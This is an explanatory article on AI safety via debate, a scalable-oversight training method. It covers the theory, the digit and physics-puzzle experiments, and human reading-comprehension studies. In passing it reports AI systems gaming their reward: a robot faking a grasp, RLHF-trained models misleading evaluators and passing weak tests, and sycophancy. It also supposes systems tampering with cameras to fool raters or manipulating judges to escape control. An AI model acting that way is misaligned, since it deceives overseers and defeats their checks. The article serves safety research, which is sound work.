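# AI safety via debate: theory, experiments, and why it has not reached deployed training

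## The supervision problem and the debate game

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, usually copies of one model, argue in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker model. Training rewards the one the judge prefers. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The method is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways a weaker supervisor can give accurate feedback to a stronger AI system.

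### Learning to look right

Developers shape a language model's behaviour largely through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed this method on Atari games and simulated robots. The method was appealing because it let people teach behaviour they could recognise but not specify. For example, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one evaluator less than an hour.

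*Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of that work, also described a failure. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth, but they could do so only because they had noticed the problem. The robot's behavior is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward by exploiting errors in its scoring instead of doing the task.

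Language models can learn to make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge the output under time limits of three and ten minutes. After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, depending on the set-up, but the share of correct answers barely changed. In one of the question-answering set-ups, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards. Without being asked to mislead anyone, the models had learned from ordinary RLHF to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write programs that passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try. The models were small, and the evaluators lacked time rather than expertise.

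Why this happens is easiest to see for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the usual form of RLHF, which maximises reward minus a penalty for straying from the original model. If the original model gives answer y the probability p₀(y), and the reward model gives it the score r(y), the ideal outcome of training is

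p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

where β measures how hard the training pushes and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Sycophancy on a given question rises exactly when the agreeing answers have a larger average value of exp(β · r) than the correcting ones. Under light pressure it is enough that they score higher on average. Suppose the original model agrees half the time and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one. With β = 2, agreement climbs to about 88%. The training adds no bias of its own here; it amplifies whatever tilt the raters' preferences put into the reward.

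One of developers' two common substitutes for the human rater is another model, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early example, a model's judgments replaced human labels for harmlessness, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. This saves human labour, but a model can be fooled too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a familiar pattern in which models trained against an ordinary AI judge kept getting higher scores from that judge but began to get lower scores from a more reliable one.

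Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), introduced under that name in *Tulu 3* (2024), replaces the rater with a program that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. This suits mathematics and code, where a known solution or a set of tests exists. Usually no such program exists for a research plan or a long policy report, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats RLVR as a complement to RLHF rather than a replacement. Some developers now write a rubric for open-ended answers and have a model score each criterion. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, the reward then depends heavily on the quality of the scoring model. The supervision problem therefore remains wherever no automatic check exists and the judge knows less, or reasons less well, than the system it is judging.

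### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues approached this difficulty by sorting tasks according to what a person can contribute. Some tasks a person can demonstrate. Others, like the backflip, a person can only recognise when done well. Past these lie questions where even a full explanation does not help, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to spot. One could train the system to point out flaws as well as to give answers. But an alleged flaw may itself be mistaken, and the person may need help to see that, and so on. Debate lets two systems carry this regress as far as it needs to go:

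1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The 2018 paper's running example is where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, so the judge would now side with her. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and he wins unless Alice can answer that.

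At two points in this exchange, the judge might have felt ready to decide without knowing the next fact. The debate therefore runs until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The exchange also leaves out almost everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches and what Alaska is like in summer. A complete case for either destination would be a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows a single branch, chosen by two opponents who have every reason to pick their best arguments. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether an expert's move was good but can watch two experts play on from it and count the score at the end.

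Some of the rules differ from those of ordinary debate. A debater who abandons an answer loses. If Alice had responded to the case for Bali by switching to Hawaii, the judge should have given Bob the win, since Bali had beaten Alaska. A debater can win by finding a fault in just one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent made several. Debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a falsehood, and both can tell the truth and compete over who explains it best. A debater may also argue that the question is too hard to settle, but the judge should reward this only if that argument survives attack.

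Human judges would be too slow for large-scale training, so the 2018 proposal has a model learn to predict human verdicts and judge most debates itself, much like a reward model in RLHF. Later researchers have also simplified the two-answer game. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which one player proposes a solution and the other, the critic, argues that it is wrong. If a fraction r of the judge's votes goes to the solution, the proposer earns r and the critic earns 1 − r.

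### The central claim

The debate game depends on the 2018 paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a debater who opens with a false answer can expect to be exposed, so the winning strategy is to open with a true one. The argument for the claim is that a liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent only needs to find one inconsistency and can steer the debate towards it. Irving and colleagues added a formal analogy in which perfect debaters let a limited judge settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE, but they said the claim itself was an empirical question and the answer could differ between settings.

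Debate can fail because of the judge. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a lie that fits the judge's beliefs may beat a sound rebuttal. It can also fail if the honest debater knows an answer is wrong but cannot find the flawed step in the opposing argument. The 2018 paper also raises the objection that training a powerful system to be convincing resembles training it to deceive. Part of the reply is that ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach a system to fool whatever scores it, and debate at least rewards someone for objecting. Rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest would remove that safeguard, since they could then agree on a consistent lie. Experiments are needed to test whether the objecting debater is good enough and whether the judge will listen.

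### Debate as a training method

In the 2018 proposal, debate happens during training, before a user asks a question. The system plays the game many times, usually against a copy of itself, and each verdict is used to adjust its weights. Opening answers that don't withstand the opponent's criticism lose reward and become rarer. After training, the system responds to a user's question with its opening answer, without needing an opponent or judge. Irving and colleagues note that the system could still simulate debates at that stage to strengthen its answers, but the method does not require it.

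The word "debate" is also used for a separate line of work, "multi-agent debate", in which several models discuss a question at run time over a few rounds and often settle it by majority vote. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) distinguish their kind of debate by having the participants address a judge, whose task is to decide which claim is correct. Run-time discussion doesn't change the models' weights, so a gain in accuracy there is not evidence about what the training game would teach. Many studies of the 2018 proposal also run debates without training any models, but they do so to measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the right answer, because a verdict that is often wrong would make a poor reward.

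### What the experiments compare

A judge who does well after a debate might have done equally well after hearing one side, so experimenters need a comparison. The usual one is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. In many studies the experimenter assigns the answer, which may be wrong. Elasky and colleagues point out that this can make consultancy artificially weak, because the adviser has to defend an answer it would not have chosen. They prefer open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for its own answer. Because no one assigns the model a wrong answer to defend in RLAIF, a win over assigned consultancy is weaker evidence of how debate would compare with RLAIF than a win over open consultancy.

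Experiments also need debaters with some advantage over the judge. In 2018 language models outperformed people at few tasks, so Irving and colleagues proposed using an information gap as a stand-in, where the debaters see an image or text that the judge does not. A capability gap, where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is worse at the task, is closer to the situation that worries safety researchers. For example, in one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the debater could solve 62.5% of a set of logic puzzles and the judge 12.5%, each working alone.

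With an information gap, a debater can solve the judge's problem by quoting the decisive passage. With a capability gap, the judge can already see the whole problem, so there may be nothing to quote, and a critic has to help the judge understand why an answer fails. This is harder for the critic, but it is a closer model of a person supervising a system that reasons better than they do.

### Worst-case and typical-case assumptions

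The standard a safety method must meet depends on what one assumes about the model being trained. Under a worst-case assumption, the model is as capable and adversarial as the designer can imagine, and a method is sound only if it would work even then. Christiano described taking this approach in his 2021 essay *My research methodology*. He looks for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with the model strategically deceiving its makers. His example of a method that fails this test is plain human feedback, used to train a system that predicts what its cameras will show and picks the plans whose predicted video people rate highest. If the system understands the world better than its raters do, it could quietly gather resources and tamper with the cameras to show the raters false video that they would like. Christiano did not know if or when this would happen,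 but he counted the method as a failure because he could not rule it out.

A typical-case assumption is that the model will behave roughly as models trained by known methods usually do, faults included. Sycophancy is one such fault. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. This behavior can be explained without assuming that the model was scheming. Under a typical-case assumption, a method is worth using if it makes such faults rarer or milder than the alternatives do, without unacceptable drawbacks.

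In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, gave a useful test for choosing between the two. If something is searching for a way past the safeguards, a rare loophole matters as much as a common one, because the search will find it. A misaligned model would search this way, but the training algorithm does not search for hostile models, so the risk there depends on how common they are among the models it might produce. Shlegeris also offers a milder reason for pessimism, borrowed from cryptography. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper on every line, although most lines have none, because a scheme that is secure against an eavesdropper will work everywhere else too. The 2018 theory of debate is somewhat similar, since it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and concerns whether a limited judge can still get the truth out of them.

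### The course of the research

- **2018:** Irving, Christiano and Amodei publish the proposal, with a small test on images of handwritten digits.
- **2020:** OpenAI researchers, after debates between people, describe the problem of obfuscated arguments: long arguments for a false conclusion whose flaw neither debater can locate.
- **2022:** A first group of studies has people argue over reading-comprehension questions before judges who have not read the full passage.
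- **2023:** Further human debates follow, along with early attempts to train language models as debaters. Theorists publish "doubly-efficient" debate, which limits the computation an honest debater needs.
- **2024:** Several groups set language models to debate before weaker judges, with and without an information gap.
- **2025:** Theorists propose prover-estimator debate as an answer to obfuscated arguments, and another group sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, built on debate training.
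- **2026:** Researchers train debaters by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with weaker models as judges.

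## The 2018 theory and what it assumed

The formal part of the 2018 proposal comes from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues used it to work out how much debaters could extend the range of problems a judge can decide. Their argument uses the problem classes P, NP and PSPACE.

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. One such problem is testing whether a number is prime. Quanta Magazine's *A Short Guide to Hard Problems* gives the example of 123,456,789,001.

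NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a much faster method than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But checking a given list of 300 names takes only 44,850 lookups, one for each pair.

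PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The running time can be very long because a machine can reuse its memory. A 100-bit counter, for example, can run through about 10³⁰ values. PSPACE includes all of NP, since a machine can try every candidate solution in turn, reusing the same memory. Researchers generally believe that NP is larger than P and PSPACE larger still, but even the first of these was unproved in December 2026, according to Fortnow's post. The debate theorem holds either way, but if P equals PSPACE, the judge could work out alone anything a debate could show.

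### From checking answers to hearing objections

To apply these classes, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with H, any polynomial-time procedure that answers yes or no. They put no limit on the AI systems' computing power, so that only supervision is scarce.

If the judge answers a question q alone, the result is H(q). A model that learns to imitate those answers can learn to solve any problem in P, but it can't solve problems that the judge couldn't. If a model is instead rewarded for proposing something that passes the judge's check, such as a list of 300 friends, it can solve problems in NP, including ones the judge couldn't solve alone.

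Some true answers have no proof that a judge could check directly. In the holiday example, there might always be a better destination than x. But if an opponent may name a rival y, the judge only has to compare the two, and x survives every possible reply only if it is the best.

Each further round of claim and reply extends the reach again. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

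| Statements before the verdict | What the verdict settles | Class | Corresponding training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Imitating the judge |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning on judged answers |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | A claim and one reply |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | A full debate |

### Counting primes by argument

Counting primes is the 2018 paper's example of what the last row makes possible. A judge can quickly test whether a single number is prime, but there are 2ⁿ numbers of up to n bits, and even the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues knew of takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps to count the primes among them.

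Take the numbers from 1 to 16. They include six primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The rules make her split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to seven. The true counts are four and two, so at least one of hers has to be wrong. Say she gives the true count for 1 to 8 and claims three primes between 9 and 16. Bob challenges the second half, Alice has to split that one too, and the dispute narrows:

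| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks this one number, finds that it is 3 × 5, and gives Bob the win. The judge's only other task was to confirm that Alice's counts added up. If Alice had said six at the start, every half that Bob could challenge would have been correct, and he would have lost. So her best strategy is to tell the truth in her first statement.

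The number of halvings grows much more slowly than the set of numbers being debated. A debate over all numbers of up to 100 bits, about 10³⁰ of them, needs 100 halvings and still ends with a test of one number.

### The theorem

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper generalises this. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer.

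The proof is short because it rests on the textbook result that any yes-or-no question in PSPACE can be rewritten as a formula like the one in the last row of the first table. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. If the formula is true, Alice can choose an opening statement and then answer each of Bob's replies so that H ends up saying yes. If the formula is false, Bob can answer each of Alice's statements so that H ends up saying no. Either way, the player with the true answer has a winning strategy.

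The textbook result comes from the same halving trick. A machine whose whole state fits in s bits has at most 2^s possible states, so it either finishes within 2^s steps or repeats a state and loops forever. Alice claims that the machine ends in "yes" and writes down its state at the halfway point. If her claim is false, either the machine doesn't get from the start to that midpoint, or it doesn't get from there to the end. Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat the process on that half. After s halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters could use this method to settle the outcome of a simulation that runs for exponentially many steps, such as one of a physical system.

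Debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory could work out the winner itself by exploring the tree of possible debates one branch at a time. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995) characterised PSPACE by debates between two players before a limited verifier, which flips a few random coins and reads only a constant number of bits of the exchange. In 2018, Irving and colleagues added the idea of using such a game to train AI systems.

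Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues later proved, in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), that a judge who uses no randomness needs to read only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. Alice writes out the judge's entire calculation, Bob points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation of about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to identify the step and three to check it. In principle, a human could judge a long calculation in very little time, but only if Bob can find the faulty step.

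### What the theorem takes for granted

The debaters' unlimited computing power matters because Bob has to know the true count in both halves to choose the right one at each split. A real model may not be able to work out these counts, which lets obfuscated arguments succeed. Theorists have since proved results for debaters with limited computing power. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, 2026), the best earlier protocol covers problems that break into subproblems in a sufficiently stable way.

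The theorem also assumes optimal play, and in the prime game a single mistake by Bob can lose him the debate. If he first challenges 1 to 8, the half Alice reported truthfully, she can answer honestly from then on and win with a false total. Suppose only one half is wrong at each split and Bob finds it 95% of the time. He will catch the lie in about 81% of debates with four halvings, but in fewer than 1% of debates with 100. Irving and colleagues hoped that near-optimal players would be mostly honest and would sometimes miss an argument, but they called this hope "far from a solid argument."

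The theory assumes that the judge is limited but never makes a mistake. The verdict depends on one small check at the end, so an error there reverses it. The judge also needs some facts that neither debater can fake. For example, two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

Finally, the halving method needs a deterministic computation, in which each state determines the next. Suppose Alice is simulating 100 coin tosses and reports 100 heads. Bob can't point to a faulty toss, because each one is plausible. He could object to the overall pattern here, but Irving and colleagues doubted that such a telling pattern always exists. The theorem holds again if the random numbers are part of the question, because the simulation then has only one correct outcome. But they thought real systems probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game,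 especially if the process was chaotic.

These conditions make the theorem weak evidence about people judging language models. Irving and colleagues themselves wrote that the complexity arguments "are analogies only" and that they didn't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They concluded only that weak supervision need not, in theory, limit what a system can safely learn, and that the limit could instead be the strength of the models and developers' ability to train them.

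### Iterated amplification

Irving and colleagues came to debate while trying to understand iterated amplification, a proposal described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). A person who cannot answer a hard question breaks it into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model, and combines the replies. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. Its copies become more helpful, so the person can take on harder questions in the next round. Unlike debate, amplification has no opponent. To count the primes up to 16, the person would ask for the count in each half of the range and add the two.

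Christiano and colleagues tested this on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program stood in for the person. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. Because a program did the decomposing, the experiment did not show whether people can break up real problems this way.

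Debate matches a definition of PSPACE by games of polynomial length, and amplification matches one by recursion of polynomial depth, so in theory they should be about equally powerful. In basic amplification, a person or a model imitating one chooses the subquestions, while in debate an opponent trained to find the weakest point chooses them. Irving and colleagues saw this as an advantage for debate when no person would think to ask the useful subquestion. It can also make debates shorter. An opponent can refute a bad choice of holiday in one move, while amplification has to run something like a knockout tournament among all the destinations. But the advantage disappears if amplification also trains its questioner to find flaws in the answers.

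### A test on handwritten digits

The 2018 paper's one machine-learning experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. Irving and colleagues first trained it to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels, then kept it fixed during the debates. Training it alongside the debaters would have required the right answers during the debates, and the method is meant for cases where nobody has them.

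Two players saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They named their digits, then took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't alter them. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

The players were untrained and chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many possible continuations of a game. Each move used 10,000 trial continuations, scored by the judge. For each image, Irving and colleagues tested all nine possible lies and counted the liar as the winner if any of them worked. They also tried a version in which the liar named no digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong one.

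| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | After debate, lie not declared | After debate, lie declared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge did much better than with random pixels, even though an opponent chose half of the pixels it saw. Most of the improvement depended on making the liar commit to one digit, which fits the argument that lies are hard to keep consistent. The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 could pass as an 8, perhaps because the honest player could not reveal a black background pixel where an 8 would have ink.

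This is good evidence that honesty had an advantage in this game. But the search came close to the optimal play that the theorem assumes, and the players could not lie about the evidence. The experiment also had no consultancy condition, so it does not show how much of the gain came from having an opponent. Nobody trained the players, so it also left open whether reinforcement learning would lead debaters to honesty.

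### When short debates favour the truth

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, asked what happens when a debate is too short to cover everything relevant. Their model, feature debate, resembles the digit game. The world is a long list of features, and the correct answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer and then truthfully reveals N features. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. A debater scores by giving an answer closer to the judge's final belief than the opponent's answer is.

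If the answer depends on at most N features, the truth wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With just one more relevant feature, the guarantee fails completely. In the worst case the judge ends up certain of the wrong answer. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble:

- Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a claim is true only if 20 conditions all hold, and the judge assumes that any condition not yet shown probably fails. The honest debater has to show all 20, while the liar can fill the time with irrelevant facts.
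- Others never settle. If the question is whether an odd number of features are "on", each newly revealed "on" reverses the answer. A judge who expects most features to be off will confidently change sides every time.
- A liar can also stall by raising a problem that sounds serious but has an obscure solution. The honest debater then has to spend one or more statements explaining it away, and the judge may run out of patience first.

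Debate works better when each fact is independent evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. The judge's belief then starts at the prior, and each fact raises or lowers its log-odds by a fixed amount. Both debaters should present their strongest facts first, and the order in which they speak makes no difference.

A short debate can still mislead such a judge. Suppose the judge starts undecided, ten facts each add 1 to the log-odds of the truth, and one fact subtracts 3. After one fact from each side, the judge gives the truth a 12% chance. After five from each side, this rises to 88%, because the liar had only one useful fact. With all the evidence, it exceeds 99.9%. Kovařík and Carey also show that the judge can safely stop early once the losing side can no longer catch up.

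"AI safety via debate" also suggests a warning sign. If the result depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The digit experiment shows this pattern in its four-pixel games. When the liar declared nothing, the honest player won 51.0% of the time moving first and 68.4% moving second. When the liar had to declare a digit, the honest player won 83.8% of the time moving first and 86.7% moving second.

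Feature debate leaves out the ability to make broad claims and be held to them, which the original proposal relies on. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge this and think such commitments are probably critical to debate's success. In the prime game, for example, players who could only reveal whether individual numbers are prime might have to go through all 16. Alice and Bob needed only four splits because Alice had to make claims about whole ranges and stand by them. The pessimistic results therefore apply best to debates in which the players mostly present individual facts.

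### The worries in the 2018 paper

Irving and colleagues discussed at length how debate might fail, including through biased judges. They argued that once judges are good enough, only the debaters' strength should limit the method, but they did not know whether people are good enough. If not, developers could take a majority vote of several judges, give more weight to those who judge well, or use debate only on questions where human verdicts are reliable.

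Even an unbiased judge might not follow the argument. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to one inference full of unfamiliar terms, and the judge has to decide whether the logic holds. The judge can do that without knowing what the terms mean, but they expected readers to be uneasy about relying on it, since a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. They also worried about conclusions that rest on many weak clues, because a debate follows a single line of argument. A debater can summarise the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary, which works when the clues simply add up but may not otherwise.

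Other worries concern training. Two debaters might both learn to be honest and then, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. One could then go back to lying and win for a while. Making each debater also play against older versions of its opponent sometimes prevents such cycles, but not always. Training had worked in games like Go, which was encouraging, but no theory guaranteed that it would work in debate. Judges might also keep changing their minds with every new statement, as in Kovařík and Carey's unsettled questions, but experimenters could at least measure this by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate.

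A capable enough debater might try to manipulate the judge psychologically, or hack the software so that both players always win. Keeping statements short would make manipulation harder, and the other debater could win by reporting the attempt. Irving and colleagues admitted that this defence might come too late if the first successful attack let the system escape control. They also expected that debate would need to be combined with other methods, since it does not address failures on unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs.

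One worry was that debate might not be able to compete with other training methods. Playing the debate game well might take more of a model's capacity than knowing the answer. In that case, systems trained by debate would be weaker than others, "and debate is less likely to be used." Irving and colleagues added in their announcement that debaters need more computation than models trained to answer directly, so less safe methods that need less computation might win out. They saw some reasons for hope. Strong models might learn to look for objections to their own views anyway, because it is a good way to think, and people may not want to rely on answers that no one can explain. But debate also needs human judgments, and even with a model standing in for most of them, it could struggle to compete with training in a fast simulated environment that needs none.

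## Experiments with human debaters

The 2018 paper left open whether people are good enough judges, and the language models of the time argued too poorly for anyone to test this. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed having people debate as well as judge. Such experiments involve no machine learning, so social scientists could start immediately, and models could replace the human debaters once they were capable enough.

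Irving and Askell thought of debate as an amplifier. It could help a judge reach answers well beyond their own ability, provided they can follow an argument and drop a bias once someone points it out. But a judge who welcomes any evidence that suits a bias would reward debaters for supplying it. Irving and Askell therefore expected debate to work above some threshold of judging ability and backfire below it. They called this only an intuition and did not know which side of the threshold people are on.

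### Finding a fair test

Suitable questions are hard to find. The experimenters have to know the answer, but the judge must find the wrong answer believable. The full case for the truth has to be too long for the debate, or the honest debater could write it out. The judge also needs a few facts to check. The judge shouldn't be able to identify the liar from the debaters' manner, because a trained model might lie fluently.

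That last condition was a problem for one of Irving and Askell's pilots. Two debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and at the end each could reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won. But a judge could expose the liar by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, since people are slow to invent details. The honest player might therefore win only because people are bad at lying.

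They also held a few informal debates on theoretical computer science before lay judges. In one, the judge said little and misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, and the judge picked the dishonest debater. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater. Two debates are weak evidence, but later experimenters also began letting the judge speak.

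### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes a longer effort at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The researchers took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that call for understanding more than calculation. For example, when an ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts in a glass of water, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one.

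Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They set the target this high because a small statistical edge would not have shown that honesty had the systematic advantage they wanted.

The experiments began with free-text debates of short statements. Crowdworkers rushed the judging, so the team switched to able, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably. A dishonest debater could pretend not to understand a question, answer it with another question, or keep returning to the most persuasive part of their case. Judges lost track of which objections had gone unanswered. In the 2018 theory, the honest debater can always steer the dispute to the flaw in the opponent's argument, but these rules gave the opponent no reason to address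 it.

More careful reading would not have solved this. As Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021, a listener who does not understand a physics problem at all cannot tell which accusation to pursue when two physicists accuse each other of a mistake. The debaters do know, so the rules should use their knowledge.

Barnes and colleagues therefore built the narrowing into the game:

1. Each player supports their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
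2. Each player may object to parts of the other's argument.
3. A player can concede an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or challenge it.
4. The next round deals with one challenged objection and nothing else.
5. The judge decides the whole debate on the final round, which should concern something small and specific.

This applies the method of the prime-counting game to ordinary arguments, but ordinary language lacks the exactness of claims about numbers. In one debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest player argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest player switched to whichever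 meaning suited the step under attack, and this was difficult to explain to a judge in 250 characters.

The remedy was cross-examination, which lets an honest debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy does not know which step is under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If it says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling, and if it says "ice and air", the claim that displacement increases. If copies disagree, the judge can see the contradiction. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

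Barnes and colleagues could not save a copy of a human debater, as is easy with a model, so they approximated it with a good-faith rule. If a player had changed an answer to suit later events, the players went back and replayed the debate. The researchers judged cross-examination promising in several examples but gave no accuracy figures for it.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) added more rules. One made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. An honest debater can win those points back by reaching a real flaw, while a dishonest one who keeps changing the subject runs out of points. None of the rules dealt with obfuscated arguments.

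These experiments are better evidence against particular rules than for any of them. A handful of debates can show that a set of rules fails by revealing one dishonest strategy that keeps working, but showing that the rules succeed would take many debates in which people try hard to win dishonestly.

### Arguments that did not help readers

Researchers at New York University chose a task that was easier to measure, answering multiple-choice questions from a dataset called QuALITY. The questions are about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. A group at the same university built the dataset and tested the questions on people who had less than a minute to search the text and on people who had read all of it. The hard questions are those that most of the hurried readers got wrong.

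For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. For each question, one writer defended the correct answer and another defended a wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quoted passages. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer, which is harder to defend.

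The 194 judges were crowdworkers with 90 seconds per question. All of them could look through the story. Some also saw the quoted passages, and some saw both the passages and the arguments. Parrish and colleagues reported accuracy for three groups of questions, which differed in how they had picked the wrong option:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy across the three groups |
|---|---|
| Story only | 62.5–70.2% |
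| Story and quoted passages | 72.3–74.0% |
| Story, quoted passages and arguments | 67.7–71.7% |

The quotes helped, but the arguments added nothing. In a later survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignore them. Parrish and colleagues suspected that this was partly because neither writer had replied to the other, which left judges to work out for themselves where the two arguments conflicted.

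Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added the replies. New writers attacked the existing arguments, again with quotes. Parrish and colleagues tried out 32 judges, kept the better half and gave them five minutes per judgment. Judges could also abstain. Under the simple incentive scheme, which made answering worthwhile for anyone at least 60% sure, the results were:

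| What the judge saw, besides the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of quotes | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Both sets of quotes | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| First quotes and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| All quotes, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

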